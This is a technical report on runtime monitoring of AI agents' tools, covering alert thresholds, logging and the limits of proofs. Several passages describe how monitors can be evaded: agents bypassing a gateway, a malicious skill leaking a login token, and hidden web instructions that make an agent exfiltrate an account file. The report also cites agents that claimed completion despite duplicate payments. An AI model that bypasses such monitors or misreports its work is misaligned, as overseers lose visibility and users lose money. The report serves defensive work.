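# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI tools: signals and alert thresholds

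## What a runtime monitor of an AI tool does

A runtime monitor of an AI tool watches the programs that AI agents call during real work and raises an alert when a program behaves in a way its owner does not allow or expect. Computer scientists have used the name "runtime verification" for checking a running program against a stated property since a workshop in 2001. Simple forms of the practice are older, such as the watchdog timer that restarts a machine when it stops responding. With AI agents, a language model chooses which program to run, and with what input, only after the task has started, so tests before release cover only part of what a tool will have to handle.

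### Tool, agent and model

An AI tool is a program that an AI agent calls or writes for itself. It may be a single function, a server that offers several functions, a skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task requires it) or another agent. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for linking language models to outside software. Under it, a server offers tools, each with a unique name and a description of its structure, and a model can find and call them on its own.

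The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, and some of its output is requests to run tools. Software around the model, called scaffolding, turns each request into a call and passes the result back. The model and scaffolding together make up the agent. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary of a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with about 140 experts, uses the same division. It sorts tools by purpose (perceiving, reasoning, acting) and, separately, by whether they can only read or can also write, and whether they work in trusted environments. The second classification is more useful for monitoring, because a write by a read-only tool is a violation whatever the tool is for.

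Distinguishing between the layers matters when something goes wrong. If a tool uses ten times its normal memory, the fault may lie in the tool's code, or the agent may have given it a file ten times the usual size. A monitor at the tool's boundary records the same excess in both cases. If the tool is itself an agent, the fault may also lie in its own model or scaffolding.

In an invented example, a company's bookkeeping agent has written itself a tool that reads invoices. The tool opens files in one folder and has a language model extract the supplier, date and amount from each. It has no network access of its own, so the agent's scaffolding carries its requests to the model. A typical run uses 200 MB of memory and 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The tool calls two others, a currency converter that fetches exchange rates over the internet and a ledger tool that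 enters the result in the company's accounts. All figures for the invoice tool are illustrative.

A signal is a quantity or event that a monitor computes from records of a tool's runs. Four kinds matter for a tool like this one:

- Resource signals measure what a run consumes, such as tokens, memory or time.
- Access signals cover what the tool reads, writes or contacts, including attempts that fail.
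- Drift signals measure change over time in the distribution of the tool's actions or outputs, which is called behavioural drift.
- Composition signals point to faults that arise only from several tools together. The invoice tool cannot send anything out of the company and the converter holds no invoices, yet the two in sequence could carry a supplier's bank details out inside a request for an exchange rate.

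### From a run to an alert

A runtime monitor is software that observes a tool while it runs and compares what it observes with a rule or with a baseline, the record of the tool's normal behaviour. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes the steps for agents. First, a run produces events. In Ferrando's architecture, AgenticRV, adapters attached to the agent's software emit these events in a common format that includes an identifier, a source, a kind, a time and some data.

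The monitor then reduces the events to a form it can compare. AgenticRV selects the fields a particular monitor may receive and translates them into its input, perhaps a yes-or-no value or a number. This step can destroy evidence. According to Ferrando, this happens exactly when two histories look identical after the reduction but require different answers, because no monitor that works from the reduced version can get both right. For example, if the reduction drops the task identifier, the monitor can't tell an approval for one task from an approval for another.

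The monitor next compares the signal with a threshold, the value at which it raises an alert. In Ferrando's definition, a monitor has a current state *q*, a function δ that updates the state and a function λ that returns a verdict. When an observation σ arrives, the monitor moves to *q′* = δ(*q*, σ) and returns λ(*q′*), which may be empty. For a token limit on the invoice tool, the state is a running total of tokens. Each call to the model adds the tokens it used, so *q′* = *q* + σ, and the verdict becomes "alert" once *q′* exceeds the threshold of 8,000. This threshold is also a budget multiple, because it is twice the typical use.

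Some monitors can return an inconclusive result as well as a pass or fail. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) presents the monitoring loop as a short algorithm that adds each new event to the history and checks every safety property against it. A violation leads to a pause, a rollback or an escalation. An inconclusive result only increments that property's counter.

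A monitor can block an operation only if the operation is held until the monitor responds. Ferrando separates events that only report an operation from events at which the adapter holds the operation until the monitors have responded. For example, a monitor that checks a ledger entry before the ledger tool writes it can keep a wrong entry out of the accounts, but if the alert comes even a second after the write, somebody has to correct the books. The record should still include a blocked write, marked as an attempt that had no effect.

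*Bounded Loops* (2026), following a 2009 survey by Leucker and Schallhart, explains that a monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observes. A thousand clean runs of the invoice tool make a good baseline, but they don't guarantee that the next run will be clean.

An alert helps only if someone has already decided what happens next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems with bodies, lists five things designers should specify for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The same list can be used for software. For the invoice tool's memory, the assumption might be that a run needs about 200 MB. The monitor would then read memory use every second, with a threshold of 400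 MB. If a run crossed it, the scaffolding would have to stop the run within five seconds, and the finance team's engineer would decide whether to restart it.

### Broken rules and unusual numbers

Some comparisons have a yes-or-no answer. The invoice tool is not allowed to write to its folder, so a single write breaks the rule, and the monitor can detect this without any history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical rules: refuse a money transfer above a set amount, allow only the tools on a list drawn up for the task, and ask the user before any deletion. To check each rule, the monitor needs only the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. Such rules take little computation to check and are easy to explain afterwards. They fail when the rule is wrong or relies on evidence that anyone could have produced. Ferrando points out that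 a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.

Other comparisons concern degree. Suppose the invoice tool normally calls the currency converter twice in a run and today calls it forty times. No rule forbids that, and the cause may be a fault or just the week when the foreign suppliers send their bills. The monitor can establish only that forty calls is far from normal, which requires a baseline and a threshold for how far is too far. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes several candidate signals, including changes in how often an agent calls its tools and the entropy of its actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It presents these as topics for research, without evidence yet that they predict failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives more practical advice, recommending automated alerts for unusual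 sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly.

Resource limits fall between statistical checks and fixed rules. *MemMux* (2026), a system for running many coding agents side by side, requires peak memory to stay within 1.1 times the budget. Peak memory varies from run to run, but once someone sets the budget, the monitor checks each run against a fixed limit.

Experience with large online services favours the simple end of this range. Google's engineers write in an O'Reilly book that they avoid systems that try to learn thresholds automatically. They make an exception for rules that detect unexpected changes in the rate of users' requests, but keep even those as simple as possible. It is less certain that this preference suits AI tools, because an agent can use a tool in ways its owner never thought to forbid, and a statistical signal may then be the only one available.

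### Counting right and wrong alerts

A monitor can make two kinds of error, and four counts are enough to measure both. Suppose the monitor checks each of 1,000 runs of the invoice tool once, and the company's accountants later determine which runs failed. The counts are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

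Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs, 20 of which are failures. The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alert. If 16 of the 20 do, it is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that raise an alert. If 49 of the 980 do, it is 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real failures, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four alerts are therefore wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because normal runs far outnumber failures.

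Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on warning engineers when an online service is in danger of missing its reliability target, defines precision the same way but calls the detection rate "recall". False alarms wear down users' trust and interrupt agents that were doing nothing wrong, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes, while missed failures let harmful actions go ahead.

Detection delay, which the table doesn't show, is the time or number of calls between the start of a failure and its alert. If the invoice tool begins to misread dates at run 310 and the alert comes at run 322, the delay is 12 runs. A monitor that catches most failures can still be of little use if its alerts come too late. Google gives the example of a rule that sends an alert only after errors have persisted for an hour. In a total outage of a service that promises 99.9% reliability, that hour uses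 up 140% of the errors allowed in 30 days. An average delay can also mislead, because it leaves out the failures that the monitor never catches.

### What NIST AI 800-4 found

The broadest survey of this field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by Rao, Keller and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines post-deployment as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. It covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, including an agent's tools, but not wider effects on the economy.

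The document draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers, with a cutoff in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' statements by theme, working from notes rather than recordings, and the team coded excerpts from the papers in the same way. The document is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't test any monitoring method or report detection or false-alarm rates that a designer could use.

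Monitoring can be sorted into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers adherence to laws and other rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers effects on human flourishing.

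Most tool signals fit the categories that Rao and colleagues define, although they do not classify tool signals specifically. Resource signals belong under operational monitoring. Access signals belong under security, and also under compliance where a law or company policy limits access. Drift belongs under functionality, where they list detecting it as a known obstacle. Composition faults have no category of their own, so a wrong total in the ledger would count as a functionality problem and leaked bank details as a security problem. A monitor at a tool's boundary cannot measure most of what the remaining two categories cover.

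Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The gaps in functionality monitoring include how to establish baselines and thresholds. The problem in operational monitoring is that logs are scattered across many machines. Operational and compliance monitoring drew a smaller share of the workshop statements and the papers than the other categories did.

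Work from later in 2026 gives little reason to think the gap has closed. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) still lists as an unsolved problem how to turn monitoring signals into rollbacks, referrals and new tests before errors spread. *MemMux* defines its own rules for comparing systems that host agents because no accepted method existed. A team that sets the invoice tool's limit at 8,000 tokens will likewise have to justify that number with its own records.

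## What checks before deployment cannot show

A test of the invoice tool shows only that the tool worked on the invoices in the test. Static verification, which checks a tool's code or specification without running the tool in its real setting, can show more. Its strongest forms prove that a property holds for every run allowed by a model of the program and its surroundings. For example, a proof that the invoice tool never writes to its folder also covers invoices that nobody thought to try.

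### What a proof establishes and assumes

Engineers produce such proofs in two main ways. In model checking, an algorithm goes through every state the model can reach, looking for a path that breaks the property. In a machine-checked proof, a programmer writes the argument and a program called a verifier checks each step.

A model checker's result depends on the model being right. Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck, in *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, write α for what the developers assume about the system's surroundings and β for the property they want. The model checker then establishes α → β, meaning that β holds whenever α does. In one of their examples, a shop's website sends card numbers to a credit card company's web service, which should answer within 15 milliseconds. The developers can prove that their site meets its deadlines if the service meets its own, but not that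 the service will, because they don't have its code and the company may change it after the proof is finished.

For the invoice tool, α would be a long list of assumptions, including that the library that opens the files works as documented, the currency converter returns rates in the expected form, nobody else edits the ledger during a run, and memory never runs out. On a day when any of these is false, the company cannot rely on even a correct proof about the tool's code.

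### When the surroundings differ from the model

The best evidence on where proofs fail in practice predates AI agents. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. The study found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it under bad network and disk conditions.

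| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Shim layer (unproved code that links the proved part to the network and disk) | 11 | The server expected one network read to return a whole request, and crashed on a partial one |
| Verification tools | 3 | With an incompatible library installed, the tool passed incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check meant to catch inconsistent data was always true |

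The researchers spent more than eight months looking but found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which the proofs covered. The faulty parts were typically a few hundred lines each. In one system, Chapar, the proved algorithm relied on a network that delivers every message exactly once, but the developers had connected it to one that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently prevent a server's clients from seeing an update.

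One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet, another of the three systems. Its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that removes duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider the guarantee part of the property they had set out to prove. Even if they were right about what the proof was meant to cover, a company could not have relied on it to rule out double payments.

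Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how often verified software fails. The pattern is still useful because the bugs were in code that relies on software its author doesn't control, and AI tools have a lot of such code, including calls to libraries, remote services and other tools. Most of the assumptions in the 2017 study were false from the start, so more testing could have exposed them, but an assumption about a remote service may be true on release day and false a month later. *Beyond Component Testing* lists this as one of five mismatches between conventional testing and agents, because conventional tests keep the environment fixed. If the currency converter's provider starts quoting yen per 100 units, the company's yen totals will be wrong by a factor of 100, even though the invoice tool's code hasn't changed and any proof about it is still valid.

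Checks that run during deployment can rest on the same kind of assumption. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, study permission gates that decide whether an agent may act on what a tool has returned. These gates generally accept the returned record as correct, although a cache or a change of data format may have given it the wrong label. In their example, an agent may approve a transaction if its risk score is at most 0.60 on a credit check, or at most 0.52 on a sanctions screen. The record is labelled as a credit check with a score of 0.46. If the true score is up to 0.10 higher, it is at most 0.56 and still passes the credit limit. If only the label is wrong, 0.46 passes the sanctions limit. If both are wrong, the true score could be 0.56, which exceeds the sanctions limit. Checking each assumption separately therefore doesn't establish that the action is safe when two of them fail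 together. Delattre and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in real use.

### When timing decides the outcome

Some faults depend on the order and timing of events that are each harmless on their own. The classic example is the time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks a condition and then acts as if it still held. In operating systems, where this problem has existed for decades, a program checks a file's permissions by name, and an attacker puts a different file under that name before the program opens it.

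Agents leave more time for this because the model has to read the first result before choosing the next call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) manually reviewed 66 tasks with at least two tool calls, taken from a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office work. They judged that in 56 of them, a later call relied on information that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. These are tasks where a failure could occur, whether or not one did. In the messaging tasks, the two calls were an average of 1.7 seconds apart. Combining such a pair into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

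Lilienthal and Hong tried to identify the risky tool pairs in advance, as a static check would. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the tool descriptions and asked which pairs could form a vulnerable sequence. A monitor built on its answers found 25% of the vulnerable cases when it ran on the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% when it ran on plans the agent had made. They attribute the misses to the fact that the descriptions don't include the user's request or the agent's plan. A newer model might do better with the same descriptions, but it would still lack that information.

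A web page can change while an agent is deciding what to do. On the Forbes home page, an advertisement loads after the rest of the page and partly covers the spot where an agent may be about to click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine pages they built and five real sites. Every agent failed on at least one of three kinds of change: elements that move, data that changes, and codes or sessions that expire. In one case, the agent is told to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent reads the page and before it clicks. Agents that find a button by its identifier often coped with moving elements, since the identifier stays the same when the button moves. This didn't help with the price, because the button was still the correct one and only the price had changed.

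Jiang and colleagues reduce the risk by recording changes to the page while the agent plans and checking that record just before it acts. If anything relevant has changed, the software cancels the action and tells the user. The check shortens the exposed period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but doesn't remove it. Research on this is still new, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of how to run such agents safely, lists only two papers on this class of faults, both described here.

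Parallel calls can cause a similar error even when nothing outside the tool changes. If two copies of the invoice tool check the ledger for the same invoice at the same moment, neither finds it and both enter it. Each copy follows its instructions correctly and would pass every test run on it alone.

Retries are the most harmful case, because the usual precaution can cause the damage. Suppose the ledger tool could also make payments, and a payment request times out. The request may never have run, it may have run but the reply was lost, or it may still be on its way. The agent receives the same timeout in all three cases. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested what agents do next with nine recent models, six simulated services and 25,930 trial runs, comparing each run with a hidden record of what the services had done.

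When the reply was lost, the six most capable models nearly always looked up the transaction before trying again, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. This check failed when the request was still on its way, because the look-up found nothing. The agent then sent the request again, and both copies went through in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice without reporting an error, the transaction was duplicated in 74% of runs. The agent reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so its own report would be a poor signal for a monitor.

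Li also proves that looking up the result before retrying can't solve this in general. Suppose the request times out at time *t*₀ and will never run. An agent guaranteed to finish the job must then send the request again within some period *T*. Now suppose the first request is merely slow and runs at *t*₀ + δ, and its effect takes a further λ to appear in a look-up. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, every look-up before the second attempt gives the same result in both cases. The agent can't tell them apart, so it sends the request again and the customer pays twice.

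Waiting longer helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before the look-up still left a duplicate in 16% of runs, and the average run took about 50 minutes. On writes that could not carry a protective label, the leading models duplicated about 30% of requests when the service offered a look-up and 13% when it didn't, because agents with a look-up trusted its answer instead of asking a human operator as the others did.

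The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. When Li let every service accept such keys and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. This drop shows that the outcome can depend on how the service works even when the agent's code and model stay the same. The services were simulated and the faults were injected, so the percentages don't predict how often a real payment will go out twice.

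### When small errors add up

A test that lasts a few minutes can't reveal a fault that takes days to cause problems. Suppose the invoice tool stays loaded between runs and fails to release 1 MB of memory after each one. A test of 20 runs ends at 220 MB instead of the usual 200, which looks like ordinary variation. No single run is unusual, but after 200 runs the tool reaches 400 MB, the threshold set for it earlier.

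The best-known failure caused by accumulated error occurred in February 1991, when a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an incoming missile that killed 28 American soldiers. US congressional auditors traced the failure to the system's clock, which counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer cut it off after 23 places, so each tick lost about 0.000000095 seconds. After about 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had reached 0.34 seconds. A ballistic missile at 1,700 metres a second covers more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong part of the sky. After one hour the error was about 0.003 seconds, which a short test would probably have missed.

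Engineers have studied this kind of decline since the 1990s under the name software aging. It covers memory leaks, files and connections that a program never closes, and rounding errors that build up as it runs. The usual remedy is to restart the program on a schedule, which clears the accumulated state even if nobody has found the fault. Restarts also make the fault harder to notice because they erase the evidence. But an agent may keep some state outside the program, in notes or files that the next run reads, and a restart doesn't clear those.

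Verified software has similar limits. In Verdi, the third system that Fonseca and colleagues studied, a server that had been offline had to request everything it had missed from the other servers. After about 200 missed requests, the reply was too big for the space set aside for it and crashed the server that received it. After about 2,500, the reply was too big for the network to carry, and the sending server stopped answering its clients. After more than 500,000, the sending server ran out of stack memory, which programs use for nested calls, and crashed. That last failure occurred in code generated from the proved part of the system. The proof was correct, but it covered only what the function computed, not how much memory it needed.

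*Beyond Component Testing* describes a similar mismatch that develops over time, because an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, components and the work around it change. Of the 262 papers it reviewed, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time, compared with 105 on behavioural evaluation. Later sections of this report cover statistical tests for slow growth and drift.

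### Tools that agents write for themselves

When an agent writes its own tool, there may be no proof that the tool is correct. The agent saves the tool after it works on the task at hand, and later tasks rely on it. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built a benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, to measure the quality of such tools beyond the task that produced them.

Each session in the benchmark is a fixed series of 11 tasks with a shared library of tools. Three tasks use tools the agent already has, two need a tool the library lacks, and two can reuse a tool the agent has just written. Of the rest, one combines several tools, one rechecks earlier work, and two involve awkward or malformed input. The full benchmark has nine sessions, but the main study used only the eight with reliable automatic grading. Those eight provided 51 graded tasks, most of which involved decoding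 unusual data formats or doing numerical work.

The study used one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and repeated every session three times. The agent wrote tools in three of the five set-ups. In one, it wrote each tool once and never revised it. In another, it diagnosed problems and rewrote the tool, and in the third, it first decided whether a tool was needed. The researchers saved 222 tools and ran each on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen, chosen to test the capability the tool was meant to provide.

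Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) gave no correct answer on any of these inputs. These were all 119 tools in the first set-up, all 19 in the second and 77 of the 84 in the third. In the same sessions, the agents completed between 31% and 34% of the graded tasks, and no check flagged the tools as faulty. A check on one task's answer can pass a tool that works on little beyond the example it was written for.

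On the deliberately awkward inputs, the faulty tools ran without crashing only a little over half the time, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's statement that they "execute cleanly" needs some qualification. The worrying failures are those in which the tool still returns a value, because a monitor that checks only for crashes and error messages will miss them.

The hidden tests are unlikely to have been impossible to pass. Reference tools that the researchers wrote by hand scored perfectly on all 16 test suites, and the same model produced a fully correct tool for one capability in all three repetitions. However, the researchers scored each tool against the whole capability behind the task that produced it, so a helper that did one step correctly could score zero because it didn't do the rest. This may have happened in a separate run with a larger model, Claude Sonnet, where the tools that scored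 zero include a short function for computing a standard checksum. The 96.8% is better read as the share of tools that did not provide the intended capability than as the share that were useless.

The figure also comes from only one small model, Haiku, so it can't be assumed to hold for the tools that leading agents write today. The Sonnet run gives some evidence that the problem isn't confined to Haiku. In one session, the agent scored 95% on the tasks while relying on a decoder that failed every hidden input. But other Sonnet tools got half their hidden inputs right, so the rate may be much lower for stronger models.

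EvolveTool-Bench shows a gap in testing during a session, not in formal proof. No one had tried to prove these tools correct, and an attempt to prove that they meet the full requirements would have failed for most of them before release. But someone would first have to write those requirements in a formal language, and models are not yet reliable at that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

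Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose three signals that a team could compute from the same records after release:

- Silent rot: the agent still completes its tasks, but a reused tool does worse on hidden tests than it did in the previous release.
- Reuse trap: the agent reuses tools more often, but a smaller share of that reuse goes with successful tasks.
- Regression delta: a task that revisits an earlier capability fails, although the task that introduced the capability passed.

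All three need either hidden tests or a reliable judgement of whether a task succeeded, which the tool's ordinary runs don't provide. For the invoice tool, the accountants could keep 50 invoices with known answers out of the agent's reach and test the tool on them each time it changes. The proposal sets no thresholds, and the study didn't test whether the signals catch failures in a deployed system.

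### What better static checks could catch

Supporters of static methods can fairly reply that many of these failures come from a poor model, and that a better one would expose them before release. This argument is most convincing for parallel calls, because a model checker can try every order of events the model allows, while a test tries only one. Hinrichs and colleagues did this for a scheme that lets programs take turns at a shared resource. They proved that two programs never use the resource at once, as long as no more than two compete for it. A team could check the two copies of the invoice tool in the same way and find the double entry without running either.

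Static reasoning can also address the retry fault. It shows that looking first isn't enough, and Li also proves that if a service carries out each key at most once, an agent can safely resend with the same key until it gets a reply. But agents may not follow this rule in deployment. With keys available everywhere, the remaining duplicates among slow requests came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second.

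Static analysis can also bound resource use. IronFleet's developers proved that every message would fit into a network packet, which was possible because they had limited the size of the data. Fonseca and colleagues would like more such proofs but consider it unclear how to extend them to the memory use of whole distributed systems. In the meantime, they suggest testing under difficult conditions while monitoring whether the verified parts use resources as expected. Even a correct bound may be too loose to serve as an alert threshold. If the invoice tool can make at most 20 calls to its model and each can use at most 8,000 tokens, no run can exceed 160,000 tokens, but a run that used 100,000 instead of the typical 4,000 would still be within that bound.

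A monitor has weaknesses that proof doesn't share. It checks only the runs it observes, so a rare order of events may go unexamined until it costs money. It also handles mainly one type of property, that something bad never happens. It can't establish that a task will eventually finish, because a task that hasn't finished yet might still do so later. Monitoring can also slow the program being watched. Hinrichs and colleagues cite a detector of timing conflicts that slowed Java programs by a factor of ten or more.

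### Combining proof with monitoring

Since a proof has the form α → β, developers can prove the implication once, before release, and a runtime monitor can then check whether α holds. In the card example, the proof covers the shop's own code and the monitor times the card company's replies. With the shared resource, the proof covers up to two competitors, so the resource-intensive detector needs to run only when a third arrives. Hinrichs and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to detect, with little overhead, whether the system has left the region the proof covers. Their position paper gives worked examples but does not measure how the combination of proof and monitoring performs in deployment.

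The 2026 surveys also support runtime monitoring, but they don't show that it works for agents. *Beyond Component Testing* concludes that established testing remains necessary but that agents also need monitoring in their real setting and fresh evidence after release. This recommendation comes from a study that classified and counted papers without judging their quality. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents, and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce it. In one study of a household agent, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%. Its guarantees, however, covered only single steps or short sequences. In another study, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes.

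No approach in that review gave reliable guarantees while also handling large systems, staying faithful to what people had asked for, and letting the agent do useful work. Dantas and colleagues also gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The case for combining the methods therefore rests mostly on the logic of α → β and on the 2017 bug study, in which the proved protocols held but the assumptions around them failed. For the invoice tool, the listed assumptions therefore become the things to monitor: the library's version, the form of the converter's replies, the time between a ledger check and the entry that follows it, and the memory still in use after each run.

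## Recording what a tool does

A runtime monitor can check an assumption only if something has recorded the relevant event. The Model Context Protocol doesn't record events by itself. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the protocol, lists the lack of a default audit trail as a separate threat, because an attacker who works through an agent may leave no evidence. A company that uses the invoice tool therefore has to choose where to record the tool's runs, and no single place captures everything.

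### One call recorded in three places

The company can record events inside the tool's own code, at a gateway (a program that relays messages between the agent and its tools), or in the operating system of the machine or sandbox where the tool runs. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

In this invented example, the agent asks the invoice tool to read a scanned invoice. The tool starts a second program, a text recogniser, to turn the image into text. A program started this way is called a child process. The recogniser leaves a temporary file in the invoice folder, where the tool is not allowed to write.

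| Place | What the record contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's code | The steps its author chose to log, and 4.8 seconds of work | The temporary file and the recogniser's memory use |
| Gateway | The file requested, 4,000 tokens, the extracted supplier, date and amount, and a success after 5.3 seconds | The recogniser and everything it did |
| Operating system | Both processes, the files they opened, the write to the folder, and 200 MB of memory | What the agent wanted and whether the amount is right |

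The gateway's record looks like a normal, successful call. Only the operating system's record shows that the tool broke its rule.

Logging inside a tool's code gives the most detail about the tool's steps, but somebody has to write it, and an agent that writes its own tool may leave it out. A compromised tool can also tamper with a log kept in its own process. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) therefore offers a recorder inside the agent's software for harmless agents and a separate gateway for untrusted ones. The gateway signs its records with secret keys. It starts the tool's server itself and removes those keys from the server's settings first, so the server can't forge a record.

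A gateway works without changes to the tool, but it records only the traffic that passes through it. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that some of the agents they found at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, were bypassing the gateway and sending requests straight to model providers. Datadog's researchers also reproduced an attack in which a malicious skill sent a login token to the attacker while the agent's software was still preparing the skill's text for the model. The model later refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent, and a record of the model's inputs and outputs would have shown only the refusal.

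A tool call's recorded duration depends on where it is measured. *TraceLab* (2026) compared two timings for 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The calls took 418.1 hours from request to result, but only 341.5 hours by the tool runner's clock. For the tool that runs shell commands, the figures were 97.8 and 33.8 hours. The difference can include start-up and waiting for permission. A time limit based on the runner's clock would therefore be much too strict for times measured at a gateway.

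### Following child processes and delayed effects

Monitors in the operating system often use eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the core of Linux. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to record when a process starts another, opens a file or connects to the network. The monitor follows each process to its child processes, so it would catch the text recogniser. It also reads the agent's messages to its model before they are encrypted and the replies after they are decrypted, which supplies some of the missing context. It links a reply to later actions if they come from the same family of processes, happen within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or use a file name or command from the reply.

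In one test, hidden instructions on a web page made a coding agent send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the first page request to the transfer. Given this record, a second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task.

These links fail when the effect comes much later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a malicious script to run every hour. An hour later the system's scheduler starts the script, and by then the agent may have exited. The script doesn't descend from the agent's process and starts long after the time window has closed. AgentLoupe gives each new request to the model a number and attaches that number to the processes and files that follow from it. When the scheduler opens the script, the scheduler picks up the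 script's number, so the monitor can trace the attack to the original request.

In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method against Langfuse, a service that records the steps an agent's software reports. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and then an unrelated program on the same machine read it. Langfuse recorded the agent's own steps but not the later reading. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat one-sided, because Langfuse can link programs that pass a shared identifier and the second program did not pass one.

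Operating-system records also have gaps. Agent-Warden does not capture files that a program reads by mapping them into memory, and its labels disappear when the machine restarts. Bao and colleagues demonstrated AgentLoupe on only two attacks and have not measured how often it links unrelated events or misses real links.

### What each record should contain

No one place supplies everything, so a monitor needs a common format for records from several. AgentSysBench, the measurement system in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), collects events from program code, gateways and sandboxes in this way. Each record has the type of operation, the component, start and end times, the size of the input and output, and the tokens and cost where available. A monitor that also checks permissions and combinations of tools needs more:

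| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Tool name and version | Comparing a run with the right baseline |
| Schema hash | Detecting a change in the tool's declared inputs or outputs |
| Arguments, or their hashes | Recognising two calls with the same input |
| Caller | Finding who or what requested the call |
| Permission decision | Separating allowed calls from refused attempts |
| Tokens, times and peak memory | Computing resource signals |
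| Result status | Separating errors, refusals and crashes |
| Task and call identifiers | Putting the calls of one task in order |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same code, and different data almost always gives a different one. If the currency converter's provider adds a field to the declared reply format, the schema hash changes even if the version number doesn't. But if the provider starts quoting yen per 100 units without changing the schema, the hash stays the same, so the monitor still has to check the values.

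*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) makes both a hash of the arguments and a short preview of them optional. A hash of the invoice file is enough to show that two copies of the tool processed the same invoice, but checking whether a payment exceeds a limit requires the amount itself.

A record of the "caller" may need several entries. Levine and colleagues recommend recording the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service recognised. If an agent uses an engineer's login, a reviewer can't tell from the account alone whether the engineer or the agent opened a customer's file.

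*Epistemic Guard* records the result of a call as one of four values: the tool finished normally, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed during the call. As a precaution, the gateway counts a crashed call as executed, because the tool may have acted before the crash. A timeout needs a fifth value, "unknown", because a request that gets no reply may still take effect, as Li showed with payments.

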